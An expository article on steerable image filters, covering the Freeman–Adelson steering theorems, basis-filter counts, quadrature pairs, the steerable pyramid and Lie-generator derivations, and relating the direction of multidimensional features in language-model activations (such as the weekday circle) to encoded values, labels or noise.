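# Steerable filters and the direction of a multidimensional feature as an encoded value

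## Filters, responses and what a direction can mean

A steerable filter is an image filter whose rotated copies are all weighted sums of a few fixed filters. To measure how strongly an edge runs at 37 degrees, a program can apply the fixed filters once and mix their outputs in the right proportions, instead of building a filter turned to 37 degrees. Freeman and Adelson (1991), in *The design and use of steerable filters*, worked out how to do this exactly and how many fixed filters it takes. The fixed filters' outputs are a short list of numbers, which one can draw as an arrow. The arrow's length grows with the contrast of the edge, and its direction gives the orientation.

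Researchers have since found similar arrangements in trained neural networks, where nobody designed them. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) reported in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that language models place the days of the week, in calendar order, around a circle. The angle on that circle resembles the angle a steerable filter gives, but researchers have to find out what the angle in a trained network stands for, which the designer of a steerable filter already knows.

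### A filter and its response

A filter is a fixed pattern of weights, and its response is the weighted sum of the input under that pattern. For example, a filter for a three-by-three patch of pixels might have (−1, 0, 1) in each row. If every row of the patch is (10, 10, 50), the patch holds a vertical edge with the bright side on the right, and the response is 3 × (50 − 10) = 120. Swapping the bright and dark values gives −120, and a uniformly grey patch gives 0.

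Lecture slides from the University of British Columbia (UBC) describe the same operation geometrically. If the nine weights form one vector and the nine pixels form another, the response is their dot product, also called the inner product. Course notes from Duke University explain that if you subtract the mean from each vector and then divide each by its length, the dot product becomes the cosine of the angle between them. For the edge above, the cosine is about 0.87 and doesn't change when the contrast of the patch halves, although the raw response drops to 60. To filter a whole picture, a program repeats the weighted sum at every position.

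A single filter's response is ambiguous, because a response of 80 might come from a weaker vertical edge or from a strong slanted one. A second filter removes the ambiguity if it is the first one turned by 90 degrees, with rows (−1, −1, −1), (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1). The vertical edge then gives the pair (120, 0). A diagonal edge, with rows (10, 10, 50), (10, 50, 50) and (50, 50, 50), gives (80, 80), an arrow that points halfway between right and down, towards the bright corner. Halving the contrast gives (40, 40), a shorter arrow with the same direction.

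The two filters span a plane through the origin in the nine-dimensional space of all possible patches. This plane is a linear subspace, a set of vectors that contains every weighted sum of its members. The two numbers in the pair are the coordinates of the response in that subspace. The sum of their squares is the energy, here 12,800, and the square root of the energy is the length, about 113. Dividing the coordinates by the length gives the direction, which a single angle specifies in a plane.

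A three-by-three grid is too coarse for exact rotation (the diagonal edge should not come out shorter than the vertical one). With smooth filters the arithmetic is exact. Freeman (1992), in *Steerable Filters and Local Analysis of Image Structure*, starts from the derivative of a Gaussian, a smooth round bump. Up to a constant, the horizontal derivative is x times the bump and the vertical derivative is y times the bump. The copy turned to an angle θ is

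cos θ × (horizontal filter) + sin θ × (vertical filter).

A filter's response is a weighted sum, so the responses combine in the same proportions as the filters. The two measured responses therefore determine the filter's response at any angle. The two fixed filters are the basis filters, cos θ and sin θ are the interpolation functions, and θ is the transformation parameter.

### Orientation and phase

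A direction in a plane of responses can stand for phase instead of orientation. A grating is a pattern of parallel stripes whose brightness varies as a sine wave. Its orientation is the angle of the stripes, and its phase is the point in the light–dark cycle where the centre of the filter falls. Lines and edges also differ in phase. When the filter is centred on a thin bright line, the brightness is symmetric about the centre, like a cosine at its peak. At an edge, the brightness rises from one side to the other, like a sine passing through zero.

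*Filter Banks*, a chapter of an MIT textbook on computer vision, builds a pair of filters for this case. One is a cosine wave and the other a sine wave, each multiplied by a Gaussian window to confine it to a small region. When the window is wide enough, they closely approximate a quadrature pair, which is two filters with the same frequency response but phases that differ by 90 degrees. For a grating at the filters' own frequency, with contrast A and phase p, the two responses are proportional to A cos p and A sin p. These responses are the coordinates of an arrow whose length, which the chapter calls local amplitude, depends on the contrast, and whose angle is the local phase. A bright line and a dark line give arrows in opposite directions, and the two kinds of edge give arrows at right angles to those.

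Two planes of filter responses can look alike even though the angle represents orientation in one and phase in the other. One can't tell which it represents from the coordinates alone. One has to know how the filters were made, or change the input in a known way and see how the response vector moves.

### Turning a curve, and turning a picture

The way a filter's weights vary with angle explains why two basis filters are enough for the Gaussian derivative and when more are necessary. The weights on a circle centred on the filter, plotted against the angle φ, form a curve that repeats every 360 degrees. Any reasonably smooth curve that repeats in this way is a sum of sines and cosines that each complete a whole number of cycles around the circle. This sum is the curve's Fourier series in angle, and the sine and cosine that complete n cycles form its nth harmonic.

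For the Gaussian derivative the curve is a single cosine, cos φ. Rotating the filter by θ slides the curve sideways, and school trigonometry gives

cos(φ − θ) = cos θ cos φ + sin θ sin φ.

Two fixed curves, cos φ and sin φ, therefore produce every rotated copy.

One example that Freeman plots adds a second cosine to give 0.75 cos φ + 0.25 cos 3φ, which equals the cube of cos φ. It has the same peak as the plain cosine but falls faster, and 60 degrees from the peak it is 0.125 rather than 0.5. A filter with this profile responds to a narrower range of orientations. Shifting it by θ now takes four fixed curves, cos φ, sin φ, cos 3φ and sin 3φ, with weights 0.75 cos θ, 0.75 sin θ, 0.25 cos 3θ and 0.25 sin 3θ. As the filter turns once, the first two weights go round a circle once and the other two go round a smaller circle three times. The energy of the four weights stays at 0.625. Each rotated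 copy still corresponds to a direction, but now in four-dimensional space. The copies trace a closed loop that covers only a small part of the possible directions.

Rotations of the plane are the standard example of a group of transformations. A collection of transformations is a group if doing one after another always gives a transformation in the collection, every transformation can be undone by one in the collection, and doing nothing counts as a member. For example, a turn of 30 degrees followed by one of 45 degrees is a turn of 75 degrees, a turn of −30 degrees undoes the first, and a turn of 360 degrees leaves everything where it was. Shifts of a picture along a line also form a group, but shifting further in one direction never brings the picture back to where it started.

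When a group acts on pictures or filters, a subspace is called invariant if the group maps every vector in it to a vector in the same subspace. The plane of Gaussian derivative filters is invariant under rotation, because rotating any filter in the plane gives another filter in the plane. The example with two cosines has two such planes, and rotating the picture by 10 degrees turns the vector in one by 10 degrees and the vector in the other by 30.

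Some groups are discrete. Adding whole numbers and keeping only the remainder after division by 7 gives a group with seven members, which describes counting forward through the days of the week. Like the continuous group of rotations, it acts by turning a circle, but in steps of a seventh of a full turn. Circles inside networks are hard to interpret partly because the circle looks the same in both cases.

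### Activations and features

A neural network computes in layers. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) describes the basic kind of layer as one that multiplies the incoming vector by a weight matrix, adds a constant vector, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to each coordinate. Each row of the matrix is a pattern of weights, and multiplying the incoming vector by that row gives a response in the sense above, so image filters and network layers begin with the same operation. An activation vector is the vector of numbers that the network holds at some point in the computation. A language model has one at every layer for each token, which is a word or piece of a word.

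The word "feature" has no single agreed meaning. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists several current uses, including single neurons (coordinates of a layer), directions in the activation space, and nodes in a diagram of the network's computation. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a feature broadly as a geometric structure in activation space that predicts the presence of some concept and causally influences the behaviour connected with it. They need the causal condition because a property can be readable from an activation vector even if the rest of the network never uses that property. Testing for causal influence requires an intervention, which means deliberately changing the activation and observing the effect.

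The simplest geometric structure is one direction. Levine's example is grammatical number, in a language model that has just read "The keys on the table". If the component of the last word's activation vector along some fixed direction predicts whether the subject is plural, that direction is a candidate feature. On this picture, an activation vector is a sum of fixed feature vectors, each multiplied by a scalar. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) defines the scalar as a measure of how strongly the pattern is present in the input. Only the scalar changes with the input, so the direction just identifies the feature.

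A multidimensional feature is a property that a network represents in a subspace of two or more dimensions and that does not split into independent one-dimensional features. Engels and colleagues, who give a formal statistical definition, mention the latitude and longitude of place names as a natural example of two separate numbers that happen to occur together. Points spread over a plane are therefore not enough to establish a multidimensional feature, and neither is a neat arrangement of directions. Networks seem to store more features than they have dimensions by letting the directions overlap. Levine illustrates this with five unrelated features in one plane, 72 degrees apart. When two neighbours are active together, reading off one of them gives 1.31 instead of 1, an error the network can tolerate if few features are active at a time. A plot of that plane alone would show five evenly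 spaced directions, even though no circular quantity underlies them.

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah proposed that, for features that really are multidimensional, direction encodes meaning and magnitude encodes intensity. If a representation is linear in the mathematical sense, features combine by addition, and scaling a feature makes it more intense. Scaling moves a point along a ray from the origin, so the meaning must stay the same along each ray and can change only with the angle. This matches the edge filter, with intensity in place of contrast. However, Olah was proposing how such features ought to behave, and he expressed little confidence that the definitions would last.

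### Three readings of the direction

If a feature occupies a plane, a method that keeps only the vector's length records how strongly the feature is present and ignores the angle. In image analysis this is often deliberate. *Filter Banks* shows squares that are solid or outlined, and lighter or darker than their background. The local amplitude marks the boundaries of all of them, while the differences between them appear in the phase. In a trained network, nobody has decided beforehand what the angle is for, and it could be at least three things.

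The direction of a multidimensional feature could be an encoded value, a quantity that the direction tracks continuously and that later computation uses. Steerable filters are the clearest example, since turning a picture by one degree turns the direction by a fixed small amount. For the weekday circle, Olah suggested that continuity would be some evidence of a multidimensional feature, for example if "midnight on Tuesday" fell between Tuesday and Wednesday. Engels and colleagues looked for an effect of this kind and concluded that the circle reflects a continuous notion of time. This reading requires that directions between the days occur on ordinary inputs and correspond to times between the days, and that later layers respond to them as those times.

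The direction could also be noise or irrelevant variation. Noise changes the angle more when the coordinates are small. If they are (80, 80), a disturbance of length 5 shifts the angle by at most two or three degrees, but if they are (3, 3), the same disturbance can produce any angle. A systematic shift can also be irrelevant. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found that adding "very rainy" to a sentence moves the weekday angle about as much as mentioning the time of day does, so it is unclear whether the small movements have to do with time. Conversely, Olah warned that variation that looks like noise around a clean low-dimensional picture may be essential to the geometry, because the network may need it to keep neighbouring points apart.

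The direction could instead label one of several discrete states. A selector switch with a setting for each day of the week also has an angle, but the angles between settings select nothing. The usual way of drawing such a circle cannot show whether the values are discrete or continuous. A researcher averages the activations for each day, gets seven points, and fits a smooth closed curve through them, so everything between the points comes from the fitting. Gupta and colleagues use the term "continuous manifold assumption" for the belief that the whole curve carries meaningful values.

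Labels can still have an order, and a network can still calculate with them. Levine describes a small transformer (the architecture behind most language models) that learned to add whole numbers modulo p, keeping only the remainder after division by p, with a "clock" method that represents numbers as angles. There are only p possible inputs, so the angles between them don't need to represent anything, but the network still uses the angles to compute the sum. Evidence that a network uses the direction therefore counts as evidence that the direction is relevant, but doesn't show whether it encodes a continuous value or a set of labels.

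More than one of these readings may also apply within a single plane. The large steps from day to day might be labels while the small displacements around each day are irrelevant, or the small displacements might encode the time. A method that keeps only the length loses nothing if the angle is irrelevant, but it loses the distinction between Monday and Thursday if the angle is a label or a value. A researcher who moves an activation halfway from Monday to Tuesday can expect a halfway meaning only if the direction encodes a continuous value.

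## Counting the basis filters that a rotation needs

Suppose the first derivative of a Gaussian gives a response of 80 at some pixel, and the same filter turned by 90 degrees gives 60. By the formula in the previous section, the filter turned by 30 degrees would give 80 × cos 30° + 60 × sin 30°, or about 99. The filter turned by 37 degrees would give 100, the largest response at that pixel for any angle.

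Computer-vision researchers already knew that derivatives behave this way. Freeman and Adelson first published the general idea in *Steerable Filters for Early Vision, Image Analysis, and Wavelet Decomposition* (1990). Freeman's thesis restates the three theorems behind their longer 1991 article. These theorems determine which other filters are steerable, how many basis filters they need, and what the interpolation functions are.

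### The steering condition

Write f[θ] for a filter f turned to the angle θ. The filter is steerable with M turned copies of itself if

f[θ] = k₁(θ) f[θ₁] + k₂(θ) f[θ₂] + … (M terms)

for every θ. The angles θ₁, θ₂ and so on are fixed in advance, the copies at those angles are the basis filters, and the k's are the interpolation functions. Each k is a single number for a given θ, the same at every point of the filter.

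To find which filters satisfy the condition, we describe each point of the filter by its distance r from the centre and its angle φ. The weights around each circle are a sum of harmonics. Freeman writes these harmonics with complex exponentials, where e^(inφ) means cos nφ + i sin nφ and i is the square root of −1. In this notation, cos nφ is half the sum of e^(inφ) and e^(−inφ), so the nth harmonic counts as two frequencies, +n and −n. A part of the filter that is constant around each circle has the single frequency 0. The whole filter is a sum of terms aₙ(r) e^(inφ), where aₙ(r) is the amplitude of frequency n at radius r.

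Turning the filter by θ replaces φ with φ − θ, which multiplies the term of frequency n by e^(−inθ). A rotation never moves anything from one frequency to another. The two sides of the steering condition can therefore agree only if they agree at each frequency separately:

aₙ(r) e^(−inθ) = aₙ(r) × [k₁(θ) e^(−inθ₁) + k₂(θ) e^(−inθ₂) + …].

Where the amplitude is zero at every radius, this reads 0 = 0 and one can drop it. Everywhere else the amplitude cancels. In ordinary sines and cosines, each harmonic n that the filter contains leaves two equations,

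k₁ cos nθ₁ + k₂ cos nθ₂ + … = cos nθ,

k₁ sin nθ₁ + k₂ sin nθ₂ + … = sin nθ,

and a constant part leaves one, k₁ + k₂ + … = 1. Theorem 1 states that a filter with finitely many harmonics is steerable with the chosen copies if and only if the interpolation functions solve these equations. For the first derivative only n = 1 is present, and with basis angles of 0 and 90 degrees the equations reduce at once to k₁ = cos θ and k₂ = sin θ.

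Since the amplitudes have cancelled, the interpolation functions depend only on the basis angles and on which frequencies are present. Freeman plots the narrow cosine-cubed profile of the previous section and also −1.25 cos φ + 0.25 cos 3φ, which has the same harmonics but is very broad. Its value is −1 at φ = 0 and still −0.875 at 60 degrees. The same four interpolation functions steer both filters. A designer can therefore reshape a filter by changing the strengths of its harmonics without changing the steering formula, and no one can work out from the formula alone how sharply the filter is tuned.

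### The smallest possible set

Theorem 2 gives the minimum number of basis filters needed to produce every rotated copy of a filter, whether or not the basis filters are themselves rotated copies. This minimum is T, the number of frequencies, positive, negative or zero, at which the filter has a nonzero amplitude. For example, cos φ has T = 2, for the frequencies +1 and −1, and cos φ + 1 has T = 3.

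Freeman obtains the lower bound by projecting onto complex exponentials and comparing the ranks of matrices. The underlying idea is to take weighted averages of the filter's rotated copies. If the copy at each angle θ is multiplied by cos nθ and the results are averaged over a full turn, every harmonic except the nth averages to zero, which leaves a filter containing only the nth harmonic. Multiplying by sin nθ instead gives the same harmonic shifted by a quarter of a cycle. Any basis that can produce all the copies can also produce these averages, so it must be able to produce two independent filters for every harmonic present, plus one for the constant part if there is one. That makes T independent filters, so the basis needs at least T members. These T filters are also a sufficient basis, because each harmonic of the rotated filter is a weighted sum of its two filters.

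| Filter | Frequencies in angle | Fewest basis filters |
|---|---|---|
| Round blob | 0 | 1 |
| First derivative of a Gaussian | +1, −1 | 2 |
| Second derivative of a Gaussian | 0, +2, −2 | 3 |
| Cosine cubed | +1, −1, +3, −3 | 4 |
| Fourth derivative of a Gaussian | 0, +2, −2, +4, −4 | 5 |

The number of basis filters needed is the dimension of the smallest subspace that contains the filter and all its rotated copies, which is the smallest invariant subspace the filter belongs to. It doesn't depend on the filter's size in pixels or on how its weights vary from the centre outwards. For some filters the dimension is infinite. *Filter Banks* points out that Gabor filters, the windowed sine and cosine waves of the previous section, can't be steered exactly. A plane wave contains infinitely many harmonics around a circle, although the high ones are weak near the centre. Such filters can only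 be steered approximately, usually with bases found by singular value decomposition.

### Sampling an angle

This count rests on the sampling theorem of signal processing. If a signal contains no frequency above some limit, evenly spaced samples determine its value at every point, provided they are close enough together. A filter's response to a given picture, plotted against the filter's angle, is such a signal. It contains only the frequencies the filter contains, so T numbers describe it completely, and T measurements at suitable angles are enough to find them. Each basis filter provides one of these measurements, and the interpolation functions combine them to give the response at any other angle.

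Simoncelli, Freeman and colleagues made the connection explicit in *Shiftable Multiscale Transforms* (1992). They considered a filter that slides along a one-dimensional signal, and asked when its responses at certain positions are enough to recover its responses at the positions in between. The condition they proved is the set of equations in Theorem 1, with distances in place of angles. They call a set of responses with this property "shiftable", and steerability in orientation is one case of it.

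They also proved that evenly spaced samples can be interpolated if and only if their energy, the sum of the squared responses, stays constant however far the input shifts. The corresponding result for orientation is that rotating the picture about the centre of the filters changes the individual responses of an evenly spaced steerable set but not their energy, so the vector they form keeps its length.

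### The second derivative, worked through

The second derivative of a Gaussian responds to lines rather than edges. Up to a constant, Freeman writes it as (4x² − 2) times the round bump, which gives a negative strip through the centre with a positive strip on either side. Substituting x = r cos φ turns the polynomial into

(2r² − 2) + 2r² cos 2φ.

The first bracket doesn't depend on the angle, so the frequencies are 0, +2 and −2, and the filter takes three basis filters. Freeman places them at 0, 60 and 120 degrees. The equations are then

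k₁ + k₂ + k₃ = 1,

k₁ − ½k₂ − ½k₃ = cos 2θ,

0.866 k₂ − 0.866 k₃ = sin 2θ,

where the numbers on the left are the cosines and sines of 0, 120 and 240 degrees, twice the basis angles. The solution is

kⱼ(θ) = ⅓ [1 + 2 cos 2(θ − θⱼ)].

For the copy at 30 degrees, twice the differences are 60, −60 and −180 degrees, with cosines ½, ½ and −1. The weights are 2/3, 2/3 and −1/3, which add up to 1, as the first equation requires. The second equation gives 2/3 − 1/3 + 1/6 = ½, which is cos 60°, and the third equation gives 0.866 × (2/3 + 1/3) = 0.866, which is sin 60°.

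One can also check the filter's own weights at the point two units to the right of the centre, leaving out the bump because it is the same for every copy. The copy turned to θ has the value 16 cos² θ − 2 there, which is 14 for the basis filter at 0 degrees and 2 for each of the others. The mixture for 30 degrees is (28 + 4 − 2)/3 = 10, which matches the direct value, 16 × ¾ − 2 = 10.

If we reverse the sign of the filters so that bright lines produce positive responses, and put a thin bright vertical line through the centre, a short integration shows that the response at θ is proportional to cos² θ. Scaled so that the largest is 100, the three measured responses are 100, 25 and 25. The weights for 30 degrees combine them into 66.7 + 16.7 − 8.3 = 75, which equals 100 cos² 30°.

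Two basis filters at 0 and 90 degrees would not have been enough. A line at 45 degrees produces responses of 50 and 50, and so does a perpendicular line at 135 degrees, so no formula could recover the orientation from those two numbers. Sampling a sound too slowly causes the same problem, because a high note and a low one can then produce identical samples.

If the line turns by 30 degrees, the three responses become 75, 75 and 0. Their energy is 11,250, the same as for 100, 25 and 25. The response to a line turned by α is 50 + 50 cos 2(θ − α). The constant 50 stays the same as the line turns, while the second term moves around a circle at twice the line's speed. The three-dimensional subspace therefore consists of one fixed axis and one plane, and only the direction within the plane depends on the orientation. That direction returns to its starting point after the line makes half a turn,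 because a line turned by 180 degrees is the same line. An edge has a bright side and a dark side, so the first derivative's direction takes a full turn to return.

### Counting from a polynomial

Designers often write filters in x and y, and converting them into harmonics can be tedious. Theorem 3 avoids the conversion for any filter that is a polynomial of order N times a round window. Such a filter needs at most 2N + 1 basis filters, or at most N + 1 if the polynomial's terms all have even order or all have odd order. This is because x and y are r cos φ and r sin φ, so a product of n of them contains only harmonics no higher than the nth and of the same parity as n. The Nth derivative of a Gaussian is the Gaussian times a polynomial of order N whose terms are all even or all odd, so it can be steered with N + 1 basis filters.

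Theorem 3 can overcount. Freeman's example is x² + y², which has order 2, so Theorem 3 gives three basis filters. But x² + y² equals r², which rotation doesn't change, so one filter is enough. Theorem 2 gives the correct count, while Theorem 3 relies on the polynomial's order, which limits the harmonics without showing which of them cancel.

Even so, both theorems give fewer basis filters than the obvious alternative of projecting the filter onto a complete set of polynomials up to order N and rotating each one. The complete set has (N + 1)(N + 2)/2 members. For N = 4 that is 15, compared with 9 for a general fourth-order filter and 5 for the fourth derivative of a Gaussian.

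### Phase, and seven filters for both

The trigonometry that turns a filter also shifts a wave. For a wave of fixed frequency u,

cos(ux − p) = cos p cos ux + sin p sin ux,

so a cosine and a sine give the wave at any phase p. It is the first-derivative formula with phase in the place of angle. The wave has the two frequencies +u and −u, and two basis functions are the minimum for the same reason as before. Simoncelli and colleagues describe the pair as spanning a two-dimensional subspace that shifting the wave leaves invariant. With a quadrature pair of filters the recipe carries over, and cos p and sin p slide the stripes of the filter along beneath a window that stays where it is.

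Freeman and Adelson wanted to control phase and orientation together. The second derivative is symmetric about its centre, like a cosine, so this requires an antisymmetric partner with the same frequency response. The exact partner is not a polynomial times a Gaussian, and Theorem 3 doesn't apply to it. Freeman approximated it with the best-fitting third-order polynomial with only odd terms, multiplied by a Gaussian. In the normalisation that *Filter Banks* uses, this approximation is proportional to (x³ − 2.254x) times the Gaussian, and the error has 1% of the signal's power.

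The odd third-order polynomial has the frequencies +1, −1, +3 and −3, so the partner takes four basis filters. These are also the frequencies of cosine cubed, and the partner can share its interpolation functions. With basis angles of 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees, Simoncelli and colleagues give them as

½ [cos(θ − θⱼ) + cos 3(θ − θⱼ)].

Steering the second derivative takes three basis filters and steering its partner takes four, for a total of seven. To get a line-and-edge filter at 30 degrees with a phase of 45 degrees, one first steers both members of the pair to 30 degrees, using the weights 2/3, 2/3 and −1/3 for the second derivative and 0.433, 0.837, −0.250 and 0.224 for the partner. One then multiplies the steered second derivative by cos 45° and the steered partner by sin 45°, and adds them. The result is a weighted sum of the seven fixed filters, in which each weight is a function of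 the angle times a function of the phase.

A filter with an intermediate phase contains all seven frequencies from −3 to +3, so by Theorem 2 rotating that filter alone takes at least seven basis filters. Steering its phase as well requires no additional filters. Steering in angle is exact for each member of the pair, while steering in phase has the 1% error of the fit.

The energy of the two steered responses doesn't depend on the phase, and it is the usual starting point for estimating the local orientation. The errors in that estimate depend on the noise and on whatever else the filter covers.

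### Fixed filters, variable gains

Freeman draws the system as a row of fixed filters followed by a row of adjustable gains. Each basis filter processes the whole picture once. The system then multiplies each filtered picture by its own gain map, which holds one number per pixel, and sums the products. These numbers are the values of the interpolation functions, so a program can choose a different angle at each pixel by changing them. Koenderink and van Doorn had used the same arrangement with Gaussian derivatives, and Knutsson and colleagues with related filters.

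In one demonstration, Freeman used the basis responses to estimate the dominant orientation at every pixel of a portrait of Einstein. He then steered the second-derivative filter along that orientation, which brought out the lines of the face and hair. The picture passed through the basis filters only once. Using a separate filter for every five degrees would have required 36 passes and still left gaps between the angles.

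Any basis works as long as it spans the right subspace. For the second derivative, the three rotated copies can be replaced with the derivatives taken twice in x, twice in y, and once in each. *Filter Banks* gives their weights as cos² θ, sin² θ and −2 cos θ sin θ. The sign of the last weight depends on which direction of rotation is positive. For the vertical line above, the three responses are 100, 0 and 0, so the response of the copy at 30 degrees is again 75.

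Each of these three filters is a function of x times a function of y, so a program can apply it as one pass along the rows and another down the columns. On a 13-by-13 grid, that takes 26 multiplications per pixel instead of 169. All three filters together take 78, and mixing their outputs adds 3 more. Running the complete basis and steering it therefore takes fewer multiplications than applying one slanted 13-by-13 filter directly, even for somebody who wants only a single orientation.

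The steering formula still holds exactly when the filters are sampled on a pixel grid, because sampling a weighted sum of filters gives the same result as taking the weighted sum of the sampled filters.

### What the designer chooses

The main decision is how narrowly to tune the filter. A profile of cos φ falls to half its peak value 60 degrees from the peak and needs two basis filters. A profile of cos^N φ needs N + 1. The fifth power halves the width to just under 30 degrees and needs six filters. Halving it again to 15 degrees takes the twentieth power and 21 filters. Other mixtures of the same harmonics can be narrower, but they usually have extra ripples away from the peak. Narrow tuning helps where several orientations meet, such as at corners or line crossings, and Freeman notes that most researchers who study such places accept the larger basis.

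In principle, the basis filters can have any angles that make the equations of Theorem 1 solvable. For the first derivative, this rules out the pair at 0 and 180 degrees, since one filter is the negative of the other, but allows the pair at 0 and 10 degrees. However, the second pair can amplify errors. Steering it to 90 degrees takes weights of −5.67 and 5.76, so if each stored response has an independent error of one unit, from rounding for instance, the steered response has an error of about eight. With basis filters at 0 and 90 degrees, the error stays at one.

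Freeman recommends spacing the filters equally over 180 degrees for this reason and for symmetry. In the evenly spaced sets of two, three and four filters above, the squares of the weights always add up to 1, so steering neither increases nor decreases independent errors. For example, the weights 2/3, 2/3 and −1/3 give 4/9 + 4/9 + 1/9 = 1. Spacing does not reduce the effect of noise in the picture itself, which passes through the steered filter exactly as it would through a filter built for that angle, whichever basis one uses.

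### The steerable pyramid

A filter of one size finds lines of roughly one width. To cover all widths, Simoncelli and colleagues built a steerable pyramid, which applies the same oriented filters at successively coarser scales. At each level, the program applies four filters, at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees, then blurs the picture, keeps every second pixel in each direction, and repeats the process on the smaller version. Each filter's frequency response varies with angle as the cosine cubed. Turning a filter turns its frequency response by the same angle, so the count is the same and the minimum is four filters. A quadrature partner for this set needs five filters, because its profile is well approximated by a constant plus the second and fourth harmonics.

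They were responding to a weakness in the wavelet transforms that were becoming popular at the time. An orthogonal wavelet transform also splits a signal into scales, and it stores exactly as many coefficients as the signal has samples. They took a signal with only one nonzero coefficient and shifted it by one sample. The energy spread across many coefficients and into other scales. Each band of such a transform has fewer samples than its filter has frequencies, so the transform fails the condition for interpolation.

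The pyramid avoids this by storing more data. With k orientations, it holds 4k/3 numbers per pixel of the original, since each level has a quarter as many pixels as the one before. For four orientations that is 16/3, or more than five times the original size. The extra data let Simoncelli and colleagues match the two views of a stereo image directly within one band of the pyramid. When the central part of a random-dot picture moved by one pixel between the views, the pyramid gave a good depth map, while a comparable wavelet band gave a poor one. Freeman reports a noise-removal test in which the pyramid reached a signal-to-noise ratio of 23.0 decibels, against 19.24 for a Wiener filter, a standard linear method. Each result comes from a single test image, but the wavelet's failure in the stereo test follows from the theory, and a better matching algorithm would not fix it.

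Simoncelli and Freeman (1995), in *The Steerable Pyramid*, generalised the design to any number of orientations, using N + 1 directional derivatives of order N at each scale. With one band, the pyramid serves the same purpose as an older, unoriented pyramid, and with two it computes the picture's gradient at every scale. Applying the same filters again and adding the results rebuilds the picture, though with a slight error if the filters are small. According to NYU's web page on the method, also titled *The Steerable Pyramid*, filtering in the frequency domain removes this error but causes more ringing (faint ripples beside sharp edges).

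The pyramid steers in orientation and position but not in scale. Simoncelli and colleagues explain that skipping positions safely requires a filter with a limited range of frequencies, while skipping scales safely requires one that covers a limited stretch of space, and no filter meets both requirements. But they built a one-dimensional transform that steers approximately in scale by keeping the response at every position. They interpolated the responses at 128 scales from its six filters.

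## Deriving the subspace from the transformation

Harmonics determine which filters one can steer in angle or position, but they don't directly determine which filters one can steer when an image is scaled or sheared. In *Canonical Decomposition of Steerable Functions*, Hel-Or and Teo start from the transformation itself. For any one-parameter transformation, they derive the subspaces it leaves invariant, and the same calculation gives the interpolation functions.

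### The generator

Their account covers Lie groups, which are groups whose transformations vary smoothly with one or more parameters. Suppose there is one parameter, τ, and that a transformation by a followed by one by b equals a transformation by a + b. Shifts along a line are the simplest case. A shift by τ replaces f(x) with f(x + τ), and when τ is tiny,

f(x + τ) ≈ f(x) + τ f′(x).

The change per unit of τ is the derivative f′(x). The operator that produces this change, here d/dx, is the generator of the group, which Hel-Or and Teo write as L. Other transformations have other generators. Each derivative in the table is taken with the other coordinate held fixed.

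| Transformation | New function | Generator L | Coordinate in which it is a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift along x | f(x + τ) | d/dx | x |
| Rotation | f(r, φ + τ) | d/dφ, or x d/dy − y d/dx | φ |
| Scaling along x | f(e^τ x) | x d/dx | ln x |
| Uniform scaling | f(e^τ r, φ) | r d/dr | ln r |

With these signs, a positive τ rotates a function clockwise, so rotating a filter by θ, as in the previous section, means setting τ = −θ.

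The generator describes only an infinitesimal step, yet it determines the whole transformation. Michaelis and Sommer (1994), in *A Lie group approach to steerable filters*, reach τ in n steps of size τ/n. As n grows, the combined effect approaches

e^(τL) f = f + τ Lf + (τ²/2) L²f + (τ³/6) L³f + …,

where L² means applying L twice. For a shift, this is the Taylor series of f(x + τ). If f is x², for example, then Lf is 2x, L²f is 2 and all later terms are zero, so the sum is x² + 2τx + τ², which equals (x + τ)².

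### The closure theorem

Let Φ be a column of n independent functions. If their span is invariant, then for every τ the transformed column is A(τ)Φ, where A(τ) is an n-by-n matrix whose entries are interpolation functions. Hel-Or and Teo call such a span an "equivariant function space".

Checking directly that a span is invariant would mean checking infinitely many values of τ. The closure theorem replaces them with one check. The span of Φ is invariant if and only if some matrix of constants B satisfies

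LΦ = BΦ,

and the transformed functions are then exp(τB)Φ. The matrix exponential exp(τB) is the sum I + τB + (τ²/2)B² + …, where I is the identity matrix.

To prove this, first suppose that LΦ = BΦ. Because B is constant, it passes through the derivative L, so L²Φ = L(BΦ) = B(LΦ) = B²Φ, and the same holds for every higher power. We can therefore replace each power of L in the series for e^(τL)Φ with the same power of B, which gives exp(τB)Φ. Conversely, suppose that the transformed column e^(τL)Φ equals A(τ)Φ for every τ. Differentiating both sides at τ = 0 gives LΦ = A′(0)Φ, so B = A′(0).

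The equation resembles the definition of an eigenfunction, a function that L merely multiplies by a number, but with a column of functions in place of the single function and a matrix in place of the number. Simoncelli and colleagues had already noted the resemblance, calling a shiftable set of basis functions a "multidimensional eigenfunction".

To apply the theorem, one finds L by differentiating the transformation at τ = 0, then applies L to each function in Φ and checks whether each result is a weighted sum of the functions in Φ. If so, the weights form the rows of B, and one then computes exp(τB).

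For the first derivative of a Gaussian, let Φ contain xG and yG, where G is the round bump. Rotation doesn't change G, so the rotation generator turns xG into −yG and yG into xG, and the rows of B are (0, −1) and (1, 0). Since B² = −I, the even-power terms of the exponential series add up to cos τ × I and the odd-power terms to sin τ × B. When τ = −θ, the first row of the sum, applied to Φ, gives cos θ × xG + sin θ × yG, which is Freeman and Adelson's steering formula.

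If L produces a function outside the span, one can add that function to Φ and try again. Teo and Hel-Or turn this idea into a procedure in *Lie Generators for Computing Steerable Functions*. Starting from the filter f, they compute the "generator chain" f, Lf, L²f and so on, and stop at the first function that is a weighted sum of the earlier ones, because every later function would also be a weighted sum of those. They prove that if f is steerable, those earlier functions form a basis of the smallest possible size.

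One of their examples is (1 + cos x)² under shifts. Its fifth derivative equals −4 times the first derivative minus 5 times the third, so the chain of derivatives stops after five functions, counting the original. Counting frequencies also gives five, because the function equals 1.5 + 2 cos x + 0.5 cos 2x, which has the frequencies 0, ±1 and ±2.

### Circles, exponentials and parabolas

For shifts, LΦ = BΦ is the differential equation dΦ/dx = BΦ, and its solution is Φ(x) = exp(xB)Φ(0). Each matrix B therefore gives an invariant subspace, and every finite-dimensional invariant subspace arises this way.

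Hel-Or and Teo extend the theorem from filters to their responses in *A Common Framework for Steerability, Motion Estimation and Invariant Feature Detection*. Moving the picture to the right by τ has the same effect on the responses as moving the filters to the left by τ. If c is the column of coordinates before the move, the new coordinates are exp(τB)c. How the coordinates change with τ depends on the eigenvalues of B.

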